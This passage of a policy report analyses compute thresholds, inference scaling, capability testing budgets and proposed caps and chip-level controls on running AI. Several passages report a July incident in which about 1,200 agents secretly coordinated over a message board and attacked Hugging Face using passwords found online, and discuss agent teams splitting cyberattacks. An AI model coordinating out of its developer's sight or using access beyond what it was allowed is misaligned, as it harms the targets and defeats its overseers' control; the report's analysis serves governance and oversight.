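### Number and speed in the EU's Code of Practice

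Independent experts drafted the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can follow to show that they comply with the EU Act. The code addresses running compute much more than the Act's threshold does.

A provider that signs the Code has to run light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that it can define by inference compute or other measures. When it looks for sources of risk, it has to consider whether the model could obtain computing power to increase its own speed, and whether the model is suited to "rapid inference, or parallelisation". It also has to consider interactions with other AI systems and whether models might collude.

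These commitments apply only to providers whose models already have systemic-risk status, usually because of their training compute. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted this part of the Code wrote that they had assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold, which applied to only a handful of models when the Act passed, may soon be unsuitable.

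### Ord's rule for trading inference against training

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that inference scaling threatens to break compute thresholds altogether. He draws on research which found that ten times as much inference often improves a model's performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much training. He combines the two in a rule of thumb, in which one order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

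**effective orders of magnitude = those of training + 0.7 × those of inference**

Ord considers a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below every general threshold in the table above. With 10,000 (10⁴) times the usual inference, it performs like a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 orders of magnitude). Ord rounds this to 10²⁷.

The extra thinking uses chips that could otherwise run more copies. Suppose an operator can run a million copies of this model at the usual amount of inference. The table shows what happens as each copy gets more, with Ord's factor of 0.7 and with the two ends of the range that he cites:

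| Inference per task | Copies at once | Effective training, factor 0.5 | Factor 0.7 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1,000,000 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 100,000 | 10^24.5 | 10^24.7 | 10²⁵ |
| 100 times | 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 10^25.4 | 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 10^25.5 | 10^26.1 | 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 10²⁶ | 10^26.8 | 10²⁸ |

The model needs about 27 times the usual inference to match a model at the EU's threshold, and about 720 times to match one at California's. At the low end of the range, 10,000 times the usual inference only just brings it level with a model at California's threshold.

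An operator could also keep all million copies running and accept that each takes 10,000 times as long to finish a task. Ord treats the two options as roughly equivalent, since the chips do the same work per day. A model that reached human-level ability this way might work more slowly than a person and at first cost more than a person's wages. Ord sees this as an advantage because researchers could study such systems before companies could afford to use them widely.

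Training a larger model allows far more copies to run at a given capability level than giving a small model more inference compute. Developers who want the most from their training compute usually increase parameters and data by the same factor, so a model with 1,000 times the training compute has about 32 times the parameters. Chips that could run a million copies of the small model could run about 30,000 copies of a larger one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. If the small model used enough inference to reach about the same level, those chips could run only 100 copies of it. Extra inference may let a small model match a large one on a few hard tasks, but it can't provide a large number of copies at that level.

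A few tasks may be enough to cause harm. Ord expects people to use perhaps 100,000 times the usual compute on a small number of important tasks first. This would add little to the total compute that a GPT-4-level model uses over its lifetime, because a single question would need trillions of tokens to make much difference.

He considers including inference in the legal threshold, but whether a model was covered would then depend on what each user did with it. Today's thresholds apply to models considered dangerous in themselves, however they are used. He also suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Regulators would then have to decide which models had been trained this way, which is harder to verify than a FLOP count.

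### Turning running compute into a better model

Developers can also use large amounts of inference to train a better model. DeepMind did this with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program's network suggested moves, a search looked many moves ahead, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search. DeepMind repeated this cycle over 4.9 million games.

With search, the final program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Its rating without search was 3,055, about as good as a human professional. Training had built much of what the program learned through search into the network, so each copy could play well without searching.

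Ord thinks language models might improve through the same kind of cycle, though he is unsure whether it would work outside games, mathematics and code. The EU would count the inference used in the cycle as training compute, but he points out that EU oversight begins only when the company deploys the model. Until then, the company could use a much stronger model internally without telling anyone outside. California's reports on internal use now cover part of this gap.

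### Whether extra thinking reaches a plateau

Ord's main caveat is that many methods of inference scaling plateau, after which more compute no longer helps. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it, and researchers could take a long time to move the plateau. But Ord notes that OpenAI had already shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

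The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since examined whether hacking performance levels off as models use more tokens. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), it gave models a simulated corporate network and counted how many steps of a 32-step attack each completed. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved results by up to 59 per cent. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the budget, without levelling off. Operators needed no special skill to get this improvement.

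Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a similar pattern from a theoretical model of reasoning, in which each tenfold increase in inference compute raises accuracy by the same amount. The compute needed for further gains can therefore become unaffordable long before the gains stop.

AISI's result weakens Ord's caveat for long tasks with many steps, although it covers only a tenfold increase and one kind of work. Plateaus appear elsewhere, as in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debating teams, where adding agents soon stopped adding independent answers. Ord's rule uses a single factor for all extra inference, but that factor may be very different for a longer attempt at a network attack than for a hundred votes on one question.

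### How the token budget changes a test result

A developer that wants to know whether its model has crossed a capability threshold has to choose a budget for the test. AISI's results on the corporate network show how much this matters:

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 16 |
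| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 |

If a developer set its threshold at completing half of the attack, Opus 4.6 would be clearly below it with 10 million tokens and would roughly reach it with 100 million. If another tenfold increase added as many steps again, Opus 4.6 would average about 22 steps with a billion tokens, the same as Mythos Preview averages with 100 million. This is an extrapolation, but it fits the kind of exchange Ord's rule describes.

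Averages can also hide the most dangerous outcome. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, an attacker has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 97 per cent chance in ten. Real attackers may not get ten attempts, since a failed one can alert the defenders.

The EU's Code requires providers to set the amount of thinking and the tools in their tests so that they do not underestimate a model's capabilities. The tests must at least match what relevant misusers could get from the model and how providers expect customers to use it. The test budget should therefore match what a plausible attacker could spend, which may be far more than a routine test uses.

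The Code's security rules give some idea of how much a serious criminal group might spend. They define "non-state external threats" as groups comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. At GPT-6 Astra's usual price of $50 per million output tokens, $1 million buys 20 billion tokens. That would pay for 200 attempts at AISI's larger budget, or more, because much of the text an agent processes is input, which is priced lower than output.

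### Testing one instance or many

Safety tests often run many instances of a model, but usually to score a single instance more reliably. In AISI's test of Mythos Preview, each of the ten attempts was a separate attack. ExploitGym scored each of OpenAI's agents separately and wasn't designed to measure what 1,200 of them could do once they found a way to communicate, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

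The Code's instructions on testing do not explicitly require providers to test groups of agents. They include compute for "parallel execution", but this means running tests in parallel. Providers must test with software and tools that match what customers will use, so a company that sells teams of agents should also test teams. This requirement does not cover groups that form without the developer's knowledge, as in July, or groups that customers build with other companies' models.

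Speed is even easier to overlook. If a test limits tokens but not time, an instance that writes 47 tokens per second can get the same score as one that writes 750. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, so a faster attacker had no advantage.

Speed might determine whether an attack succeeds against a real defender. An attack that requires an agent to write two million tokens would take almost 12 hours at 47 tokens per second and about 45 minutes at 750, ignoring time spent waiting for other computers. A company that detects and stops intruders within four hours would defeat the slow agent but not the fast one, even though both are equally skilled.

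### Thresholds for the pace of AI research

Some capability thresholds describe what a single system can do, such as replacing an entry-level researcher. Others describe a rate, such as the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. Testing a single instance can't show whether a company has reached that threshold, because the pace also depends on how many instances work on research, how fast they run and how many chips are left for experiments.

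OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mixes the two approaches. In the 2025 version, AI self-improvement reaches the "High" level when a model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when there is an AI research scientist of superhuman ability, which is a matter of skill, or when a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks) and that pace is sustained for several months. A large number of AI researchers of ordinary ability could meet the second condition.

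The formal models of research imply very different workforces for these two rates. The table gives the total research labour a company would need, as a multiple of what it has now:

| Model of research | Labour needed to double the pace | Labour needed for five times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.7 | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| λ = 0.4 | 5.7 times | 56 times |
| CES with fixed chips, q = −0.4 | 5.2 times | 1,700 times |
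| CES with fixed chips, q = −1.2 | impossible | impossible |

For a company with 4,000 researchers, doubling the pace of research at λ = 0.4 would take the labour of about 23,000 people. By Epoch AI's method, OpenAI's chips could already run several million AI workers, which would be more than enough if those workers could do everything that researchers do. But if the supply of chips for experiments limits research and q is −1.2, no number of workers would even double the pace.

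Because of this, the same model could be below a rate threshold at a small company and above it at a large one. A company could also cross the threshold without training anything new, by moving chips from serving customers to its own research. It would then need stronger safeguards for a model that had already passed its tests.

Rates are also hard to measure. Anthropic's figures for code and staff output both show gains well above twofold, yet the company judged in August 2026 that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. The company that has to apply the safeguards also chooses the measure, so outsiders need to know how it calculated the rate.

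Measuring the rate of progress also gives a late warning. OpenAI's condition requires several months of faster progress, and at four weeks per generation, the company would have gone through several generations of models by then. A skill test can warn earlier, but it may miss a large group of less capable agents. So it makes sense for OpenAI to use both conditions, provided that it acts on whichever it meets first.

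### When a group crosses a threshold that no member does

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills and tools but are not generally intelligent individually. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI". A developer that tested each agent separately would find none above the threshold.

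A made-up example shows how much dividing a cyberattack among specialist agents could raise its chance of success. Suppose the attack has five stages, and a general-purpose agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. It would complete the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time. Five specialists, each with a 90 per cent chance at its own stage, would complete it 59 per cent of the time. If each of the four handovers between them also had a 20 per cent chance of failing, the figure would fall to 24 per cent, about eight times the single agent's rate.

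The experiments on teams give this idea limited support. Kim and colleagues found large gains in financial analysis but no average gain across their tasks. A group is therefore most likely to cross a threshold when the work divides into parts, or when only one of many attempts needs to succeed, as in searching a network for a weakness.

The Hugging Face incident is the best real example so far, although the agents in the group were nearly all copies of one highly capable model. Wijk and colleagues thought the group did some things that no single agent of similar ability could have done. But they did not test whether one agent could have carried out the attack alone, so the incident doesn't show that the group crossed a capability threshold that its individual members had not.

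Mixed groups would be harder to regulate than copies of one model. If a customer combined five specialised models from five developers, each trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, none of the models would bring its developer under the state laws, and New York would not treat the customer as a frontier developer. The European Commission could designate one of the models, but it would have to show that the model itself matched the capabilities or impact of the most advanced models.

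## Whether computing power is a fair measure of an AI system's power

The case for governing AI through computing power contains two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that training a model with more compute makes it more capable. The second is that a company or government with more compute for running AI can do more with it in total. Either could be true without the other. A firm could download someone else's model and, with enough chips, run a million copies without training anything. A laboratory could have the world's best model but too few chips to run it for more than a handful of customers.

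### Training compute and the ability of one model

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the first claim on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, using this regression:

**log-odds of the score = compute + release period + developer + remainder**

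The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Ten times the training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies that ratio by 2.2. A model that would have scored 50 per cent would therefore score about 69 per cent.

Across the whole sample, compute explains only 32 per cent of the differences in score. The developer explains another 14 per cent, and nearly half comes from differences between individual models, probably including how companies fine-tuned them. Even after allowing for the company and the release period, the main developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. By the slope above, two such models with equal training compute could score 78 and 50 per cent.

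Compute matters much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, to its compute. For GPT-4.5, the best model in their last period, the figure is 88 per cent. Training compute grew roughly 5,000-fold between the two. But this comparison uses only two models, and the more capable GPT-4 came out in the same period as Llama 2, so compute at the real frontier probably grew much less.

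Regulators can usually find the next very capable model by looking at the largest training runs, but they can learn little about which of two mid-sized models is more dangerous by comparing the FLOP used to train them.

Small models may also look more efficient than they are because the study did not count all the compute used to produce them. It calculates training compute only from a model's parameters and training tokens, which leaves out the compute a larger model used to write any of the training text. The study estimates that Microsoft's models are about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's are 2.3 times as efficient. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text from larger models, which could explain part of its lead.

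### A first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds but calls compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Training compute correlates imperfectly with loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and each factor depended only on the one before it, compute would have a correlation of about 0.5 with risk and explain about a quarter of the variation in risk. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

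They therefore want a threshold to decide only which models deserve a closer look. Tests of each model's capabilities would then determine what safeguards it needs. The EU's Digital Services Act works in a similar way. An online platform with 45 million monthly users has to assess its risks, but the number of users doesn't determine what the platform must do about them.

Heim and Koessler think it matters more that a first filter is easy to apply and available early than that it is precise. A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. With a given training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold usually gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in computing, so a threshold at that level would not affect small firms. Capability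 tests measure risk better, but they can only be run once a model exists.

Improvements made after the main training run complicate the choice of threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that they are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 30, and suggests setting the threshold lower to leave a safety margin. To cover every model that could become as capable as an unimproved one trained on 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator would have to set the threshold at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold.

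### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a fixed threshold. Her best-known examples are small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. She attributes this to cleaner data and better training methods. She also argues that models can improve after training by using more compute to produce each answer, a point Ord later developed into his rule for trading inference compute against training compute.

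These examples exaggerate the problem, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 8B therefore had about a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. It also came out seven months later. Still, it did better with far less compute, which makes it a real exception to the rule that more compute means more ability.

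Hooker also points out that no law includes a justification for setting its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, occur in models far below either threshold. Dubach writes in a personal blog post, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, that Hooker has since made a similar case in *On the slow death of scaling*, using the same examples.

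Heim and Koessler reply that she misunderstands what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. Compute thresholds were never meant to deal with privacy or bias, for example, which call for rules on all models or on particular uses. This answers the point about known harms, but it is a weaker answer to the point about prediction, because a threshold set too high lets dangerous models through untested.

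Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would keep up with a changing field, but it could miss dangerous models. If a model can help somebody make a pathogen today, an equally capable model released in three years will be able to as well, even if it is average by then and falls below the threshold. A risk index could catch that model if the index included the right tests, but regulators would have to wait for the results.

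### How fast a fixed amount of compute gains in ability

Researchers disagree widely about how quickly training becomes more efficient. Estimates of how much less compute a given ability needs each year include about 3 times, about 6 times and 16 to 60 times. The data from Mertens and colleagues show how a single set of models can produce such different answers:

- Progress shared by the whole field was worth 7.5 times the compute between their first and last periods. The midpoints are about 20 months apart, which gives 3.5 times a year.
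- The least compute with which a major developer could reach a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold. If that took from January 2023 to the end of the data in March 2025, it comes to about 6 times a year.
- Including small developers, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold, or about 60 times a year.

The first figure describes the typical model, and the last describes the most efficient one. A record model may have learned from larger ones, or its developer may have trained it for the test. But a regulator still has to take the records seriously, because a threshold fails if even one small model below it has a dangerous ability.

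The table shows how much a fixed amount of training compute gains at each rate. The last column uses the regression slope and applies to a new model trained with the same compute as one that scored 50 per cent a year earlier.

| Gain per year | Doubling time | What 10²⁵ FLOP is worth after two years | Score after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 9 × 10²⁵ | 59% |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 65% |
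| 16 times | 3.0 months | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 72% |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 80% |

The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP dates from October 2023. After three years of threefold gains in efficiency a year, a developer could match a 2023 model of that size with 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With sixfold gains a year, it would need only 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

One proposed solution is to state thresholds in "effective compute", such as 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 levels of efficiency, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* objects that there is no agreed way to calculate it. Depending on the method, the correction after two years could be a factor of 9 or 3,600.

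Efficiency also changes how many instances the same chips can run. If developers increase parameters and training data in equal proportion, a model that needs 6 times less training compute also needs about 2.4 times fewer FLOP per token, so an operator could run about 2.4 times as many instances at the same level of ability. Across the full range of estimates, the number of instances could multiply by 1.7 to 7.7 each year.

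### Open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its users need no training compute of their own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes open models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind" the best closed ones.

How far open models lag behind the best models determines how long a company's training compute gives it an advantage. If they trail by six months, anyone with enough chips will be able to run a model as good as today's best in six months. The developer of an open model also can't recall it, and other people can train it further. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a lower compute threshold for open models for these reasons.

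### Running compute as a measure of what an actor can do

If two companies run the same open model and one has ten times as many chips, that company can run ten times as many instances, either to serve more customers or to work on its own projects. If all its instances worked on one research problem, the gain would be smaller, about 2.5 times the progress at a parallelisation exponent of 0.4. When companies have equally good models, the compute available to run them is a reasonable measure of who can do more.

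The computing power used to run AI is also unusually easy to observe. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a supercomputer with 20,000 H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Its owner has to find a site, obtain permits and arrange the power, and satellites can usually see the building. An inspector inside can count the chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas there is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

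Compute can also be taken away, even from a hacker. A hacker loses access to a chip once the owner notices, but one who steals a model or an algorithm keeps the copy.

The outside of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a model, serving customers or doing work unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the compute used to run a model predicts its impact less well than the compute used to train it predicts its ability, because some uses matter far more than others. For example, a model only has to design a new pathogen once, and the design can then spread without any AI. One person can also do a lot of inference on far fewer chips than training requires, especially with a compressed version of a model. Counting chips therefore works best for finding large AI workforces, and can easily miss a small, dangerous use.

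### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Compared with the estimates of what each laboratory uses, the largest holdings look like this:

| Company | H100-equivalents owned | Used by its own AI laboratory |
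|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 1.6 million (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | no estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | no estimate |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.0 million (Meta Superintelligence Labs) |
| Oracle | 1 million | no estimate |
| OpenAI | very few | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | very few | 1.2 million |

Google owned about three times as much computing power as OpenAI used, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI thought Google DeepMind was behind both OpenAI and Anthropic in coding with agents. About half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Oracle rents chips to OpenAI and is not known for models of its own.

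Companies can rent out the chips they own. This year, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. A regulator who counted only owned chips would attribute this computing power to xAI, even though Anthropic was using it to run Claude.

Chinese companies also show that ownership is a poor guide to ability. They owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American owners, but they make some of the leading open models. The figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap.

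Ownership figures are more useful for identifying who could withhold chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of total AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government that wanted to restrict somebody's computing power could therefore do much of this by dealing with these five companies. The shares could differ by another measure, since a chip's rated speed may not match its speed in use.

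Owners also use many of these chips for work other than leading language models. Epoch AI estimates that the five laboratories with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest probably ran smaller language models, recommendation systems and models for images, biology and robotics, among other things. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the total. If their share is 20 per cent and their computing power keeps growing a third faster than the world's, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. The number of chips in the world would then be a much better guide to the leading laboratories' computing power than it is now.

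### Purpose, access and the task

By the earlier estimate, the chips that served OpenAI's customers at the end of 2025 could have done the work of about 13 million people. Epoch AI puts the number of users at around a billion, so each would get about six minutes of work per day. The users also want different things, and one may ask ChatGPT to write a complaint while another asks it to reject the complaint, so their combined use isn't equivalent to 13 million workers pursuing one goal.

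The 1,200 agents on the message board in July accomplished more against Hugging Face than millions of unconnected conversations could have, because they had a common obstacle and could share what they learned. Counting the chips they used would not have revealed this advantage.

OpenAI could reassign its chips, so its total running compute gives a rough upper limit on the AI workforce it could put on one project. To find out how many instances actually share a purpose, a regulator would need records of what the company runs internally.

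An AI system's power also depends on its access and tools. The July agents might have achieved nothing with the same amount of computing if they had not found passwords online. One instance that controls part of a power grid could do serious damage alone, while a million instances that can only write text for cautious readers might do very little. Adding instances also doesn't help with every task. At Minecraft, some teams of agents did worse than a single agent.

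### Which comparisons compute supports

Comparisons of compute are most reliable when the model, the date and the purpose are the same. Suppose company A has 1.2 million chips and uses 10 per cent of them to run AI researchers, while company B has 600,000 and uses 40 per cent. If both run the same model, B has twice as many AI researchers as A, although it has half as many chips in total.

If A's model is a year ahead in efficiency, at the sixfold rate, A can run about 2.4 times as many equally able instances on each chip, making its research workforce about 20 per cent larger than B's. Even a careful count of the chips doing research would therefore wrongly put B in the lead.

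Training compute is a more reliable measure of capability when the models are similar and the difference in compute is large. Among large general-purpose models trained at about the same time, one with ten times the compute of another is very likely to be more capable. The comparison is unreliable between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, or between a general model and a specialised one. It is also unreliable when compute differs by only a factor of two or three, because differences in training methods could easily make the model with less compute more capable.

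Regulators can infer more from a large amount of compute than from a small amount. A company that trains with 10²⁷ FLOP, or can run millions of instances, can do a great deal, so a regulator has good reason to ask what it is doing. But low compute doesn't show that a system is safe, which is why the 2023 US executive order on AI set a lower compute threshold for biological models.

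## Proposals to limit or monitor the computing power used to run AI

No law limits how much computing power a company may use to run a model. One 2025 proposal would cap how fast a single AI system can compute. Another from that year would put nearly every large group of AI chips under international inspection, mainly to stop companies from training new models. Both proposals depend on checking what chips are doing, and a September 2026 survey examines which tools exist for this.

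### Aguirre's two caps

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should stop companies from building superintelligence. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. He expects superintelligent systems to run hundreds of times faster than people and to form groups larger and more effective than any group of humans, so he wants limits on running AI as well as on training it.

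Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the chapter that contains the detailed plan, proposes two caps:

- 10²⁷ FLOP on all the computation that goes into any output of a model, including its training
- 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the rate at which one AI system computes while it runs

The first cap is ten times the threshold in the American state laws, and no model had used that much computation when Aguirre wrote. The second is the rated speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. Companies would have to report systems above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s). Anything above either cap would be illegal until countries agreed to raise that cap.

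Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He uses it anyway because rivals will trust a ban only if they can check that everyone is obeying it. Inspectors can count operations, but they would argue over whether a system is superintelligent. He also expects the rules to directly affect only a handful of companies, since few make advanced chips.

Besides the caps, he proposes that developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable be liable for any harm those systems cause, even without proof of negligence. A developer could escape this strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it uses no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow.

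### What counts as one system

A cap on one system needs a rule for where the system ends. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* base the rule on a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation that could have changed a given output. This includes training, data preparation and earlier outputs from other models. The graph goes back until it reaches a point where a person made a significant change to the input. The running rate is then:

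**running rate = compute added since the previous output ÷ time since the previous output**

Two customers who use the same model in separate conversations are using two systems, because neither conversation can affect the other. The two systems share the training compute, but that is the same for every output and so doesn't add to the rate. Ten agents that read each other's messages are one system. By this rule, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 began as separate systems and became one when they started using the shared message board. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, so even an honest company could misjudge how large its systems are.

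The rule is stricter about distilled models than New York's law is. If a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model on text from a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the small model's total under the rule is slightly above 10²⁶ FLOP. Under New York's law, only the 10²⁴ FLOP would count.

Stopping at significant human input also affects how a company's agents are counted. Agents that pass work directly to each other all belong to one system, but groups of agents may count separately if their results go to staff who then write substantially new instructions. The running cap therefore mainly restricts AI that works without people. This fits Aguirre's aim of preventing a runaway process, but the cap does not limit a company's total AI workforce.

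If each of a system's outputs builds on all the earlier ones without significant human input, a system running at the full 10²⁰ FLOP/s would reach the total compute cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, even if its training had used no compute. At a tenth of that rate, it could run for about three years. For a long autonomous research project, the cap on total compute could therefore be the tighter of the two caps. But one table in the appendixes applies that cap only to training, and on that reading the project could continue indefinitely.

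### How chips would enforce the caps

Many phones contain security hardware that accepts only approved system software and lets the owner lock a stolen phone remotely. Aguirre proposes putting similar features in AI chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages and would be controlled by a "governor", which could be the manufacturer, a public agency or several bodies that have to agree.

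The governor could license a fixed number of operations, after which the chip would stop until it received a new licence. The governor could also limit the size of a cluster by listing which other chips each chip may connect to, or set a maximum speed for running a model. It would check a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to return a signed message. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

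Aguirre would introduce these measures in stages. The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, it would require them to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a governor to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then create an agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could raise or lower the caps.

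### How many workers the running cap allows

A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the running cap allows it to write 500 million tokens per second. How many workers this represents depends, as before, on the definition:

| What counts as one worker | FLOP/s for each | Workers at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed, 380 words per minute | 1.7 × 10¹² | 60 million |
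| GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 5.6 × 10¹² to 5.6 × 10¹³ | 2 to 18 million |
| Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 |
| Aguirre's estimate for text at human speed | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These workers never stop, so each is worth three people who work eight hours a day.

Aguirre's own estimate makes the cap look far tighter than it is. He bases it partly on a figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token for the original GPT-4, but at two FLOP per parameter, that would take a model with 280 trillion active parameters. The figure is probably a typo for 560 billion. With 560 billion, one copy running at the seven tokens per second Aguirre assumes for human thought would need about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and the cap would allow 25 million copies instead of tens of thousands.

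He also gives a much higher figure for models that reason at length. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each ARC-AGI puzzle. A person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds, so matching human speed would take about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and the cap would allow only one such system. But at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, his estimate implies that o3 used 5 to 50 billion tokens per puzzle, while even the larger budget in AISI's simulated network attack was only 100 million tokens. Still, the comparison with human speed shows that the cap could restrict a system that uses a very large amount of computation on each problem.

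Epoch AI estimates that the chips running models for all of OpenAI's customers delivered about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in late 2025, slightly more than the cap. One autonomous project could therefore legally use almost as much computation as ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services combined did then. The limit is tighter if regulators count the chips' rated speed, as Aguirre's approximation for a cluster suggests. OpenAI's chips had a combined rated speed of almost five times the cap. At OpenAI's apparent efficiency of about 24 per cent, a cluster rated at the cap would support only about a quarter of the workers in the first two rows of the table.

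Groups of agents that have already caused concern would be far below the cap. Suppose each agent writes 50 tokens per second and uses ten times as much computation for reading as for writing. The 1,200 agents on the July message board would have used about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly an eighth of the level at which a company would have to report them. Anthropic's 30,000 research and engineering agents would use about 3 per cent of the cap if they all formed one system. The AI 2027 scenario's 600,000 superhuman researchers, writing 430 tokens per second each, would use about half of the cap with a model of this size, not counting the computation for reading. Romeo Dean assumed a larger model, which could put them over the cap.

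The cap does even less to limit the speed of individual instances. An instance writing 2,200 tokens per second, the fastest rate reported for Amazon's new chips, uses 4.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. More than 200,000 instances could run at that speed within the cap.

A cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would therefore stop an autonomous system from growing far beyond the scale of a large AI company's operations in 2025, but it would not prevent a collective superintelligence if a few million well-coordinated workers are enough to form one. Aguirre partly concedes this, writing that compute limits are unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless they are quite low, which is why he relies on liability and licensing for systems below the limits.

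### A treaty against training new models

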